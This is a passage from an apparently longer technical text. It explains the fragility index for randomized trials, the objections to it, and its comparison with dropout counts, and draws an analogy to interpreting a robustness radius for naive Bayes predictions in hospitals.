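Medical statisticians have had a similar argument about the fragility index, which measures how easily a trial's conclusion would change. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. Many trials count events such as deaths in two groups and call the difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the treatment had no effect. The fragility index is the smallest number of patients in the group with fewer events whose outcome must change from "no event" to "event" for the result to stop being significant.

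Suppose a small trial has 1 event among 100 treated patients and 9 among 100 controls, while a large trial has 200 among 4,000 treated patients and 250 among 4,000 controls. Both have a p-value of about 0.018 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts. The fragility index is 1 for the small trial and 9 for the large one, so the index, like a radius that uses p(f), can separate two results that look equally certain. As a share of all patients, the index is 0.5% for the small trial and 0.1% for the large one, which reverses the order. Which result counts as more robust therefore again depends on how one measures a change.

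In *The Fragility Index: a P-value in sheep's clothing?*, Carter, McKie and Storlie (2017) objected that the index is so closely tied to the p-value that it mostly presents the same information in another form. For example, in a trial with 100 patients in each group and 9 events in the untreated group, having no events in the treated group instead of one lowers the p-value from 0.018 to 0.003 and raises the index from 1 to 2. Among trials of the same size, the two numbers move together much as entropy and r_COR do with two classes.

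The best reply is that the index is a number of patients, so it can be compared with other numbers of patients. Walsh and colleagues compared it with the number who dropped out of each trial, whose outcomes were therefore unknown. In 53% of the 399 trials they examined, more patients had dropped out than would have needed a different outcome to change the result. A p-value can't be directly compared with the number of dropouts, even where it ranks trials in the same order as the index, because it is not a number of patients.

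The comparison is still a worst case, because it assumes that all the missing outcomes would have counted against the result. Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem in *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications* by allowing only changes in outcome that are likely enough. This builds an assumption about the likely errors into the index.

A robustness radius could gain the same advantage over entropy if users had a figure to compare it with. A hospital with labelled records from several past years could calculate how far the distribution moved from year to year, at least for the components of a naive Bayes model, and compare those movements with the radius of a new prediction. The next movement may not resemble past ones, but a doctor can interpret a radius of 0.07 more easily if they know that the distribution usually moves by 0.02.
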